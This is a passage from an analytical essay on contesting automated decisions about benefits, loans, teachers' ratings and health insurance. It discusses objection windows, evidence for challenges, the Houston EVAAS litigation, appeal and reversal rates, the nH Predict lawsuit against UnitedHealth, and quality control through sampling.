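The three designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people using them still did much worse in those cases than people without AI. The designs did not improve the overall result. The averages imply that participants did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%, which cancelled most of the gain. A benefits agency could still find the designs worth using if the AI's mistakes are mainly wrongful refusals, which do far more harm than wrongful awards.

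The experiment found no significant difference between waiting for the suggestion, deciding before seeing it and asking to see it, so it gives no reason to think delay works better than the other two. Because it tested only a short wait on a low-stakes task, it also cannot show how long a caseworker needs.

A more useful finding for designing a window is that participants who waited did so before they saw the AI's answer, which gave them time to form their own view. Joan's caseworker sees the proposed refusal as soon as she opens the file. If the agency only disabled the "approve" button for 20 minutes, she would spend those minutes with the software's answer in front of her. It would be better to hide the proposal until she has read the file and recorded a provisional decision. The agency would then also know how often the proposal changes her decision, and whether the changes are for better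 or worse.

A more recent experiment tested questions instead of delay. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues asked 214 people to review an AI's plan for a writing task. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more demanding. Adding the second question did not seem to help and may have made things worse. But participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so an agency should not choose between such prompts by asking its reviewers which they prefer.

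The most useful prompt for Joan's caseworker might be "Which record does this refusal depend on, and is it still correct?" An agency could test the prompt by planting the same errors in three sets of files, one with the prompt, one with a minimum review time and one with neither, and comparing the share of errors caseworkers catch in each.

### The staff a minimum time needs

Suppose an agency handles 10,000 cases a month and has 960 reviewer-hours, such as eight people who each spend 120 hours a month on reviews. The average time available is

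960 × 60 ÷ 10,000 = 5.76 minutes per case

A 20-minute minimum would require about 3,333 hours (10,000 × 20 ÷ 60). That is roughly three and a half times as much time, so the agency would need 28 reviewers instead of eight.

| Rule | Hours needed | Cases reviewed with 960 hours |
|---|---|---|
| About 5.8 minutes for every case | 960 | 10,000 |
| 20 minutes for every case | 3,333 | 2,880 |
| 20 minutes for 2,000 serious cases, 2 minutes for the rest | 933 | 10,000 |

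If the agency adopts the minimum without hiring anyone, its backlog will grow by 7,120 cases a month and reach almost 43,000 after six months. The rule is meant to protect claimants from hasty refusals, but at 2,880 reviews a month, the newest claimant will then wait well over a year for any decision.

The third rule fits the hours the agency already has, but two minutes isn't enough time to read a complicated file. The agency should treat the 8,000 less serious decisions as largely automated and check a random sample thoroughly. It should also count only time spent reading and checking the file toward the minimum, since a reviewer can leave one file open while she works on another.

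### Emergencies and waivers

*Goldberg* recognised that officials may sometimes act first and hold a hearing later, when the private interest is less important and delay would endanger the public, such as when they seize mislabelled vitamins or food unfit to eat. Few benefit decisions are like this, because paying an ineligible person for another four weeks costs money but rarely endangers anyone. If a thief has taken over a claimant's account, the agency can stop paying into that account and pay the real claimant another way.

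In most emergencies involving benefits or healthcare, the claimant is the one in danger. A patient who needs treatment today cannot wait for a ten-day review, so the rule should let a clinician approve the treatment immediately and leave any dispute about payment until later. This exception to the waiting period should not allow an immediate refusal.

A claimant should be free to give up her objection window, for instance to reach a tribunal sooner. *Goldberg* likewise required a hearing only for recipients who wanted one. But the agency should ask her only after she has seen the proposed refusal and its reasons. If the waiver were a box on the original application form, Joan would have to decide whether to give up her right to object before she could know that the household record was wrong.

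Waivers by officials need tighter limits, if the law allows them at all. A named official outside the team with the backlog could approve each waiver, give a written reason and set an end date. The benefit would resume after that date unless a hearing had taken place. A backlog should never count as an emergency. If an agency waives the window in 3% of cases in a quiet month and 40% in a busy one, its managers are probably using waivers to clear the queue.

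## Giving people the evidence they need to contest a decision

An objection window gives Joan ten days to object, but to object effectively she has to show that the refusal is wrong. Many proposals would give her an explanation of how the software reached its result. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such explanations rarely justify overturning a decision, and that people need other kinds of evidence.

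### Four levels of error

The two standards for judging Joan's refusal also apply to a bank that wants to lend only to people who will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "normatively correct" if it meets the first standard and "epistemically correct" if it meets the second. Let y = 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if she would default. A decision of 1 means approval and 0 means refusal.

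| Decision | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct, d* | d* = y | What the bank would decide if it knew whether she would repay |
| Epistemically correct, d | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0 | What it would decide if it knew her true features, x, and the real probability of repayment, p(x) |
| Actual, d̂ | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0 | What it does decide, using the features on file, x̃, and the model's estimate, p̂ |

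As before, τ is the cut-off. "Normative" refers only to the bank's own aim, which may or may not be a good one.

The applicant can contest the decision when it differs from a correct one. Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker levels, which concern people whose data are close to hers.

| Level | What is wrong | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't match the facts about her | d̂(x̃) ≠ d* |
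| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't match what her true features warrant | d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x) |
| Somewhere contestability | The model gets the decision wrong for someone similar | d̂(z) ≠ d(z) for some z near x̃ |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone similar | p̂(z) ≠ p(z) for some z near x̃ |

The two lower levels give her very little basis for contesting the decision, because nearly every model is wrong somewhere. A model that predicts 0.31 for a similar applicant when the real figure is 0.30 is "somewhere inaccurate", even though everyone may have received the right decision.

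### What an explanation reveals about a loan refusal

To test common explanation methods, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers. The model refused one applicant's request for a loan of 1,344.

A counterfactual explanation finds a small change to a person's data that would have changed the decision. For example, one applicant would have got the loan if she had asked for 38 more. This seems absurd, since a larger loan is usually harder to repay. If two nearly identical applications deserve the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong. But she can't conclude from this that the bank should have approved her, because the mistake could be approving the larger loan.

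An example adapted from one in the paper shows how. Suppose the cut-off for a loan is a 0.50 chance of repayment, and the model's estimates are double the real chance for one group of applicants. An applicant in that group with a real chance of 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused. Another with a real chance of 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and a loan. The model is badly wrong about both applicants, but refusing the first is still correct.

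LIME, a second method, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one person to estimate whether each feature raises or lowers her score. For the same applicant, it indicated that asking for more money raised her estimated chance of repayment. This is even weaker evidence, because a model can get the direction of a feature's effect wrong without getting any decision wrong. Suppose that, among similar applicants, the real chance of repayment falls from 0.30 to 0.20 as loans get bigger, while the model's estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.30. With a cut-off of 0.50, the bank would still be right to refuse them all.

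Anchors, a third method, looks for a short rule that settles the model's decision for almost all similar applicants. For another refused applicant, the rule combined a low category of current account with a loan of more than 31 months. She might reply that good savings should be enough for approval. If she is right and has good savings, the refusal is wrong, but she could have argued that without the explanation. She would still have to prove that good savings are enough. The dataset classed her as a good credit risk, so the refusal was a mistake, but the explanation did not prove it.

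All three arguments also depend on rules of thumb that can fail. A bank may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and very high earners sometimes have unstable incomes.

The strange advice to borrow more was still a useful warning about the model, which was right 68% of the time, when approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. A bank that sees an explanation like this should investigate its model, even if the explanation can't show what a particular applicant deserves.

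### Three kinds of evidence that can overturn a decision

The first kind comes from equally good models that produce different decisions about the same person. Developers make many choices with no right answer, such as the random number used to start training, and different choices produce different models. Freiesleben and colleagues propose training a set of models by the same process, with these choices made at random, and counting how many would approve the applicant.

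Suppose 60 out of 100 models would refuse her and 40 would approve her. If she should get the loan, 60 models are wrong, and if she shouldn't, 40 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. In general,

chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the share approving and the share refusing

The 40% figure is the chance of error before the bank picks a model, not the chance that her refusal is wrong. If her real probability of repayment is below the cut-off, the refusal is correct however many models put it above. But unless the bank has a good reason to prefer its own model, it can't justify relying on one that puts her below the cut-off rather than one that puts her above it. That seems enough to require a fresh decision by someone with more information, but not to guarantee her the loan.

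The size of the disagreement matters too. If every estimate falls between 0.58 and 0.62, she is a borderline case. If they range from 0.30 to 0.90, the models have learned little about people like her, and the bank has less reason to use any of them. Even 100 models that agree can all be wrong if they were trained on the same faulty data. A bank that trains only a few models will also tend to underestimate the disagreement. If the true split is even, the minimum chance of error calculated from ten models will average about 38%, instead of 50%.

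A decision based on wrong data is simpler to contest. Correcting Joan's household record lifts her estimate above the 0.60 cut-off, and the agency can hardly dismiss the new estimate without questioning the model it uses for everyone else. But if the correction had raised her estimate only to 0.57, the refusal would stand under the agency's rule. Joan therefore needs to see her new estimate as well as correct the record.

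The third kind is a fact that the model does not use and that outweighs its score. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have identical data and 500 of them would repay. Their chance of repayment is 0.50, so a bank with a cut-off of 0.60 refuses them all. But 200 of the 1,000 have a signed job offer, which the model does not use, and 170 of those 200 would repay. Their chance of repayment is 0.85, so they should get the loan. If the bank took job offers into account, it would make 330 wrongful refusals and 30 wrongful approvals, instead of 500 wrongful refusals.

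Freiesleben and colleagues offer a theorem that extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the probabilities are exact. This holds for a cut-off of 0.50 but can fail for others. Suppose a bank approves applicants whose chance of repaying is at least 0.60. It approves 200 applicants who each have a 0.62 chance, and expects 76 defaults. New evidence then shows that half of them have a chance of 0.59 and half 0.65. The bank now refuses the first half, 59 of whom it expects would have repaid, and approves the second, 35 of whom it expects to default. The expected number of mistakes rises from 76 to 94. The evidence still helps by the bank's own standard, because a cut-off of 0.60 implies that a wrongful approval is one and a half times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

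### Who holds the evidence, and who must produce it

Neither the bank nor the applicant has everything they need. Only the bank can train alternative models, and it holds the data it used, but the applicant knows whether those data are accurate. She also has the job offer, but the bank may never have collected data showing how much a job offer matters, so she has to persuade an employee to take the offer seriously.

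Freiesleben and colleagues would require organisations to report how far equally good models disagree, to show people their data, to let them try a limited number of alternative inputs, and to accept new evidence. They argue that the GDPR's right to an explanation may already cover much of this. They acknowledge that these measures could be expensive, but question whether an organisation that can't afford them should automate the decision.

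Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, sets out a more detailed procedure. He describes five ways in which a challenge can fail:

- The person gets no reasons.
- She gets reasons but can't test them.
- She has evidence but nowhere to take it.
- The appeal body has no clear standards.
- She wins and nothing changes.

Laws on explanation deal mainly with the first problem, and Stewart wants "evidentiary rights" to deal with the second.

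Under Stewart's proposal, a person has 30 days after an adverse decision to ask for access to a test version of the system. She can submit up to 50 altered versions of her application and see the resulting scores, but not the model's code or training data. The organisation must use the version of the model that made the decision, and if it has not kept that version, the presumption favours her. She has grounds for appeal if a change that ought to be irrelevant takes her across the cut-off or moves her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, or more than 5 if she is close to the cut-off. The organisation must then justify the difference. Stewart treats these numbers as a starting point for regulators, and his estimate of how much scores vary by chance rests on informal testing.

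In his example, a 58-year-old engineer called Maria scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a cut-off of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This suggests that the software penalises age, which could be unlawful whatever her abilities. It doesn't prove that she would be good at the job, so in Freiesleben and colleagues' terms it may show only an error somewhere near her case. Moving the burden of proof also makes weak evidence more useful, because the employer has to explain the result and Maria doesn't have to discover its cause.

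Joan would probably not know which 50 changes to try, so Stewart suggests that standard tests using 10 to 15 of the queries could run automatically, with a plain-language report and publicly funded help for harder cases. An organisation might also program its test version to behave better than the real one, so he wants regulators to make unannounced checks.

Stewart's evidence for the proposal is weaker than his headline figures make it look. He collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms, of which 120 had ended. People who obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases (93%), while those who did not won 1 of 11 (9%). The quality of the explanation they had received made almost no difference. But Stewart coded the cases alone, some of his tables give slightly different counts, and he accepts that lawyers tend to take cases they can already prove. In some disputes, such as several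 Dutch cases against Uber and Ola, the drivers appear to have won access to data itself, so counting these as wins by people who had access overstates the link. The figures fit the modest claim that it is hard to win without evidence, but they can't show how many more people would win if everyone had it.

It is also unclear who would have to make such a right work. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design. The experts discussed an algorithm that France's family benefits agency used to flag possible fraud, considering the positions of both the agency and a fictional claimant it had flagged. They thought that policymakers, standards bodies, data protection authorities and developers shared responsibility, but that nobody had clearly divided the work among them. One expert feared that an agency that did the job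 properly would receive more challenges than it could handle.

The experts also distinguished describing how a system works from justifying its use. A claimant might learn that her irregular income raised her risk score without learning why the agency considers it fair to investigate people with irregular incomes. She needs the description to contest her own score and the justification to contest the system. The interviews record what experts expect, so they don't show which rights claimants would manage to use.

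### The Houston teachers

Teachers in Houston had a right to a hearing but no way to check the main evidence against them. In 2011 the city's school district began rating them partly with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS. The model compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the Texas average. For several years student performance counted for half of a teacher's overall rating, and the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

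The teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how little of the scoring anyone could check. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district never audited the scores. It admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores, and the teachers' expert tried and failed despite having much greater access. The district accepted that errors could occur, but would not promptly correct a score even after someone found an error in it.

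Texas law allowed a teacher facing dismissal to present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, but these rights were of little use when no witness could show how the software had produced her score. Even if she described her achievements in the classroom, she had no way to find out whether SAS had attributed the wrong students to her. Daniel Santos, one of the plaintiffs, was rated "ineffective" despite having won teaching awards, according to the American Federation of Teachers, the local union's parent organisation.

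Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss the claim that the district had denied teachers due process, as Courthouse News reported. Due process requires that a teacher receive the reasons for her dismissal in enough detail to show any error, and he found ample support for the argument that these teachers had not received that much detail. The two sides settled in October 2017, according to Education Week (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended dismissals based on these scores in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

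Like the Medicaid recipients in Idaho, the teachers had to go to court to establish that they needed this evidence. Their union, with more than 6,100 members, could afford three years of litigation, which a single claimant like Joan could not. The district could not hand over information that SAS had never given it, which gives public bodies a reason to secure access to the software before they sign a contract.

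### Scoring how contestable a system is

To measure contestability before a dispute reaches court, an agency could use the Contestability Assessment Scale that Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) propose in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*. The agency rates its system on eight properties, divides each rating by its maximum, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results to get a score from 0 to 1.

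| Property | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 |
| Traceability | 0.12 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 |
| Auditing | 0.10 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.07 |

Under these weights, explainability counts far more than people's ability to use an explanation. Giving people the information they need for a successful challenge is one of ten items under "ease of contestation", so it adds only 0.007 to the score, while a fully explainable model adds 0.30. A system that nobody can contest would lose all the marks for openness and ease but could still score 0.81.

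The worked examples have the same problem. A hospital system for reading chest X-rays scores 0.551, although patients cannot contest its results. An automated loan system gets the maximum score for safeguards, although the bank does not promise to protect applicants from retaliation if they complain. The paper gives the loan system a total of 0.44, rising to 0.62 and 0.85 after improvements, but the figures in its table add up to 0.513, 0.801 and 0.960.

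Moreira and colleagues accept that the ratings are subjective, but the questionnaire is still a useful checklist because it covers fees, languages, deadlines and record storage, all of which an agency can change. Treating some items as minimum requirements would be safer, because a system closed to the people it affects would then fail regardless of its other ratings.

Even a better score would measure only the procedure. To measure its results, an agency could take 100 past refusals that it knows were wrong and give independent advisers only what the claimants received. If the advisers can successfully challenge 20 of the refusals, claimants without an adviser will probably succeed in fewer.

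### When the standard itself is the problem

All three kinds of evidence hold a decision-maker to its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this approach because most disputes never reach a court, and an organisation will find it hard to reject an argument based on rules it has already accepted. They acknowledge that a decision can meet those rules and still be unethical, for instance because past discrimination shaped the data.

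The Houston ruling has a similar limit. In the due process claim, the court used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had calculated the score correctly from the right data. It considered separately whether the score measured good teaching. According to Midpage's case summary, *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, a Tennessee court upheld a similar scoring system as a blunt but permissible tool. A teacher with full access to the software might therefore prove that her score was miscalculated and still be unable to challenge the use of test scores to judge her.

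Joan's neighbour has the same difficulty, because the agency applied its 0.60 cut-off to her correctly. She could still win by showing that she does need help on most days, but many people in her position will lack the proof. Her best argument may be that the cut-off is wrong. If b is the harm of a wrongful refusal and c the harm of a wrongful award, the cut-off that minimises expected harm is

τ = c ÷ (b + c)

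With the earlier figures of $20,000 for a wrongful refusal and $1,000 for a wrongful award, the cut-off should be about 0.05. A limited budget might force the agency to set it higher, but the agency would then be rationing care and should say so. With its current cut-off, the agency treats paying someone who doesn't qualify as worse than leaving someone without care. The neighbour can't make this argument by testing her own application, however many queries she gets.

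Some experts interviewed by Schmude and colleagues thought that individual challenges would achieve little against a system "badly designed on purpose" or one aimed disproportionately at vulnerable people. They saw more promise in collective action and in involving affected people before anyone builds the system.

Houston's teachers later challenged how their district set its standards. In August 2023 their union sued over a new evaluation system, arguing that the district had broken state law by developing it without input from teachers and others, according to Texas AFT's *Changes in the Works for State's Teacher Evaluation System*. This time the teachers did not have to prove that anyone's score was wrong. A judge temporarily halted the system, as Community Impact's *Harris County judge issues temporary order halting Houston ISD evaluation system* (2023) reported.

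## Running appeals and reading their results

Even if Joan can prove that her son has moved out, someone with the power to change the refusal has to consider the proof. American proposals for regulating AI have mostly favoured checks on whole systems, such as audits and impact assessments. An audit might show that an agency's software treats people with arthritis badly and lead to a better version next year, but it wouldn't get Joan her payment. The legal scholars Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that people should also be able to challenge decisions about themselves, including decisions by private companies.

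*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises their case. A right to contest lets people put right errors that an opaque system would otherwise hide, protects fairness and consistency, and makes the system's decisions more legitimate. Kaminski and Urban also sort appeal systems into four types, according to how much the law settles in advance. A "contestation rule" fixes details such as notice and deadlines, while a "contestation standard" grants a right to contest and leaves the details to others. Either kind can stop at procedure or also state the grounds on which a challenge succeeds. For Joan, the four types might look like this:

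| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | She has 30 days to object, and the agency must reply within 14. | The same deadlines apply, and the agency must decide again if she shows that a record was out of date. |
| Standard | She may contest the refusal. | She may contest a refusal that is inaccurate or unfair. |

Article 22 of the GDPR is close to the bottom left cell. The US Fair Credit Billing Act, one of Kaminski and Urban's case studies, is much more specific. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, and the card company must investigate and may not collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Joan would probably do better under a detailed rule like this one, because a standard would let the agency that refused her write the procedure.

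### Designing an appeal

A system that lets only the refused person appeal will fail people who are too ill to do so. In Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide US public health insurance for older people, a patient's doctor can appeal for her. An agency could also let charities or unions appeal for a group, which would help people who each lose too little to justify appealing alone.

Deadlines can exclude people too. A Medicare Advantage insurer must normally give at least two days' notice before it stops paying for a stay in a nursing facility, and the patient has until noon on the day before coverage ends to request a fast outside review. Speed matters here, but a frail patient with no family nearby could easily miss that deadline. Putting most of the time pressure on the institution would be safer, for instance by requiring payment to continue whenever it fails to answer an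 appeal on time.

The reviewer should be independent of whoever made the decision, and the appeal should reach the reviewer with little further effort from the claimant. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. In health plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the US federal insurance marketplace, patients have to request outside review. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that they did so for only about 4% of rejected appeals. In an earlier KFF survey, only 34% of marketplace customers knew they had a right to outside review.

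Legislators must also decide whether the reviewer judges the case afresh or only checks whether the caseworker's decision was reasonable on the information she had. Joan could lose on the reasonableness test even if she qualifies for the payment, because the file listed an adult son at her address. For a decision based on software, a fresh judgment is usually better, since the worst errors may be in the records and the score that the caseworker relied on.

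In most systems, a successful appeal corrects only one case, and even that correction may not last. In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked how many patients had won an appeal and then been refused the same or similar care again. They also asked how soon patients who had won the right to stay in a nursing facility received another notice ending their coverage. A better rule would stop the insurer from refusing the same care again unless the patient's condition had changed, and would require a search for other people affected by the same mistake.

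### How often people appeal and win

The reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that are overturned, varies widely even within one programme. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests for approval before treatment, in whole or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

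*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers a narrower group. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, which helps people recover after a hospital stay. Patients appealed 18% of those denials and won 95% of those appeals.

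In the UK, a claimant who is refused Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the main disability benefit, must ask the benefits department to reconsider before she can appeal to an independent tribunal. In about 2019, claimants succeeded in roughly 15% of these mandatory reconsiderations, but in around three-quarters of tribunal hearings.

| Type of decision | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeed |
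|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, treatment requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 81% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facility admission, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network bills for past treatment, 2024 | Under 1% | 34% |
| PIP, mandatory reconsideration, about 2019 | – | About 15% |
| PIP, tribunal hearing, about 2019 | – | About 75% |

The gap between the two British stages is surprising, because reconsideration should remove the most obvious mistakes and leave the tribunal with harder cases. Tribunals probably overturn more decisions partly because they hear from claimants in person and often see new evidence. People who persist may also have stronger cases. But officials seem unlikely to have caught most of the errors, given how often an independent panel disagreed with them. People who gave up after the first rejection never reached the tribunal, where claimants usually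 won.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the 2025 reversal rate at 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43% in marketplace plans. The Medicare Advantage figure is not directly comparable with the 81% for 2024 because it covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers and is weighted by enrolment. The differences between programmes may partly reflect how appeals are handled. HHS OIG has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers review appeals more carefully because an outsider will check any refusal they uphold. If so, a high reversal rate can reflect a good appeal system as well as bad first decisions.

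Averages also hide differences between treatments. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that the same 19 insurers reversed 95% of appealed refusals for skilled nursing, but only 43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals. The insurers' association AHIP replied that many refusals result from faulty paperwork, such as a doctor submitting incorrect information. An insurer that reverses a refusal after receiving a missing scan may have judged the original file correctly. But the patient still had to wait, often in a hospital bed, for care she was entitled to. If missing documents cause most reversals, insurers could ask for them before refusing.

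### The people who never appeal

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 10% of them appeal and 80% of those win, the appeal system corrects 80 refusals and leaves 920 uncorrected. The agency could truthfully report that wrongly refused people who appeal usually win. In general, the share of wrongful refusals that appeals correct is

share who appeal × share of those who win

so a low appeal rate limits the result however good the reviewers are. The next table compares some possible improvements. The last row assumes that half of the 1,000 refusals came from one outdated database, and that a single successful appeal leads the agency to correct all 500.

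| Change | Corrected | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 920 |
| Every wrongly refused person who appeals wins | 100 | 900 |
| Twice as many people appeal | 160 | 840 |
| One success corrects all 500 cases with the same error | 540 | 460 |

Perfect reviewers would help only 20 more people. Searching for similar cases helps 460 more, even though the other 500 people still have to appeal individually. The gain from searching depends on how many errors share a cause. Software tends to repeat its mistakes, so a search is likely to find more errors among its decisions than among decisions people made one by one.

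Critics of an institution often mistake its reversal rate for its error rate. Of every 1,000 treatment requests that Medicare Advantage insurers refused in 2024, patients or doctors appealed 115. Insurers reversed about 93 of those refusals and upheld 22. Nobody appealed the other 885. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the share of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all 885 were correct, to 97.8%, if none were.

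Examining refusals that nobody has appealed would narrow that range. HHS OIG did something close to this for a 2022 report. Reviewers examined a random sample of 250 refused requests from June 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that patients or doctors appealed. Evidently, either people with strong cases were much more likely to appeal, or those who appealed often won by adding documents. If the 13% share held in 2024, insurers still wrongly refused more than 500,000 requests that year.

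### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known lawsuit over AI and health insurance relies on both a high reversal rate and a very low appeal rate. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), the families of two Medicare Advantage patients accused UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth of using an AI model, nH Predict, to override doctors' judgment about how much care patients needed. They claimed the company knew the model had a 90% error rate and kept using it because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

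One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The article says nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient should need. It also reports that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

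UnitedHealth denies that software makes these decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but may not refuse it. Any possible refusal goes to one of about 122 medical directors, licensed physicians who review the patient's clinical information individually. The company describes nH Predict as a tool that helps staff and patients plan for future care. It also told InsuranceNewsNet that coverage decisions are made by medical directors under Medicare's criteria, "not by AI."

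According to the newsletter, the plaintiffs' 90% figure is the share of challenged refusals that the company eventually reversed. Like any reversal rate, it doesn't show how often the tool was wrong about patients who never appealed. HHS OIG found that insurers reversed 97% of the appealed nursing facility refusals that naviHealth had issued, and Healthcare Dive reports a rate of 99.7% for UnitedHealth. These rates are alarming, but they concern requests for admission, whereas UnitedHealth stopped paying for Lokken during his stay. They also don't separate the effect of nH Predict from the effect of naviHealth's staff and policies.

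The court may never have to decide how accurate the tool is. Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue. The main issue is now whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The plaintiffs could win by proving that it broke this promise, without proving that the decisions were wrong. UnitedHealth could win by proving that a physician decided every case, even if those physicians usually agreed with mistaken predictions.

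The plaintiffs should at least learn much more about how UnitedHealth used nH Predict. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment. The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It does not have to disclose the source code, data or rules. For this dispute, the records on staff incentives may be more useful than the code, since they could show whether coordinators were free to disagree with a prediction.

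Three years after the families sued, no court has ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage, and no judge has certified the case as a class action. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the request to certify a class and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. At a hearing on 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to others, so those dates may have moved. The court also let UnitedHealth Group add a new defence, the filed rate doctrine (UnitedHealth Group, *Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026), which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. Three days later, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026),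 the company again denied the central allegations. It accepted that Lokken's plan had not covered his care after the refusal, and stated that someone had filed appeals on his behalf.

Lokken's family was among the minority who appealed, but the appeals did not restore his coverage. A lawsuit might eventually compensate them, but lawsuits are too slow to get patients the care they need.

### Looking for errors without waiting for an appeal

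The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974) that large welfare programmes can't rely on hearings to make their decisions accurate. Few claimants appeal, and many of them are poorly placed to argue a case against an agency. Correcting one refusal on appeal also does little to change how thousands of front-line staff decide later cases. Mashaw thought agencies should borrow quality control from industry by defining what counts as an error, regularly checking samples of decisions, and using the results to improve training, instructions and management. He also argued that due process itself could require this.

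His argument applies well to automated decisions. A random sample includes people who would never appeal, and it can reveal wrongful approvals, which the people who benefit from them won't challenge.

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals tried a version of this idea. The Board decides appeals from veterans who were refused disability or other benefits. For nearly 15 years it randomly selected about 5% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of staff lawyers. If the team found a legal error, it wrote to the judge, who could correct the decision before the Board issued it. Because the selection was random, researchers could compare the reviewed decisions with similar unreviewed ones.

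Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and Marcus (2020) found in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board's review programme had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed reviewed decisions to the courts, or on how many faults the courts found in them. They attribute this largely to how the Board used the programme. Its managers reported the results as an accuracy rate, which gave them a reason to count only the clearest errors. The Board regularly reported accuracy above 90%, while the court that reviews its work sent back most of the decisions veterans appealed.

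Those two figures describe different groups of cases, so they could differ even if both were measured honestly. The lack of any effect on the reviewed decisions is harder to dismiss. The programme may have made judges more careful with every draft, since any draft might be selected, and comparing reviewed with unreviewed cases would miss that improvement. But the courts still found fault with so many decisions that a large general improvement seems unlikely.

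Appeals still miss most of the people who need them, so the study does not refute Mashaw's diagnosis. But it shows that an agency can run quality control for years without improving its decisions, particularly if it uses the same number to find errors and to make managers look good. To avoid this, an agency could have outsiders define what counts as an error and decide the sampled cases afresh, without seeing the original result. It should also compare its reported accuracy with appeal results. If reviewers passed 95% of a group of decisions and a tribunal later overturned half of those that people appealed, someone should read the overturned files and work out what the reviewers missed.

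Quality control can't replace individual appeals either, because Joan needs help this week and her file probably won't be in the sample. Better quality control should reduce the number of people who need to appeal, but people should still be able to appeal the errors it misses.

### AI-written appeals and AI reviewers

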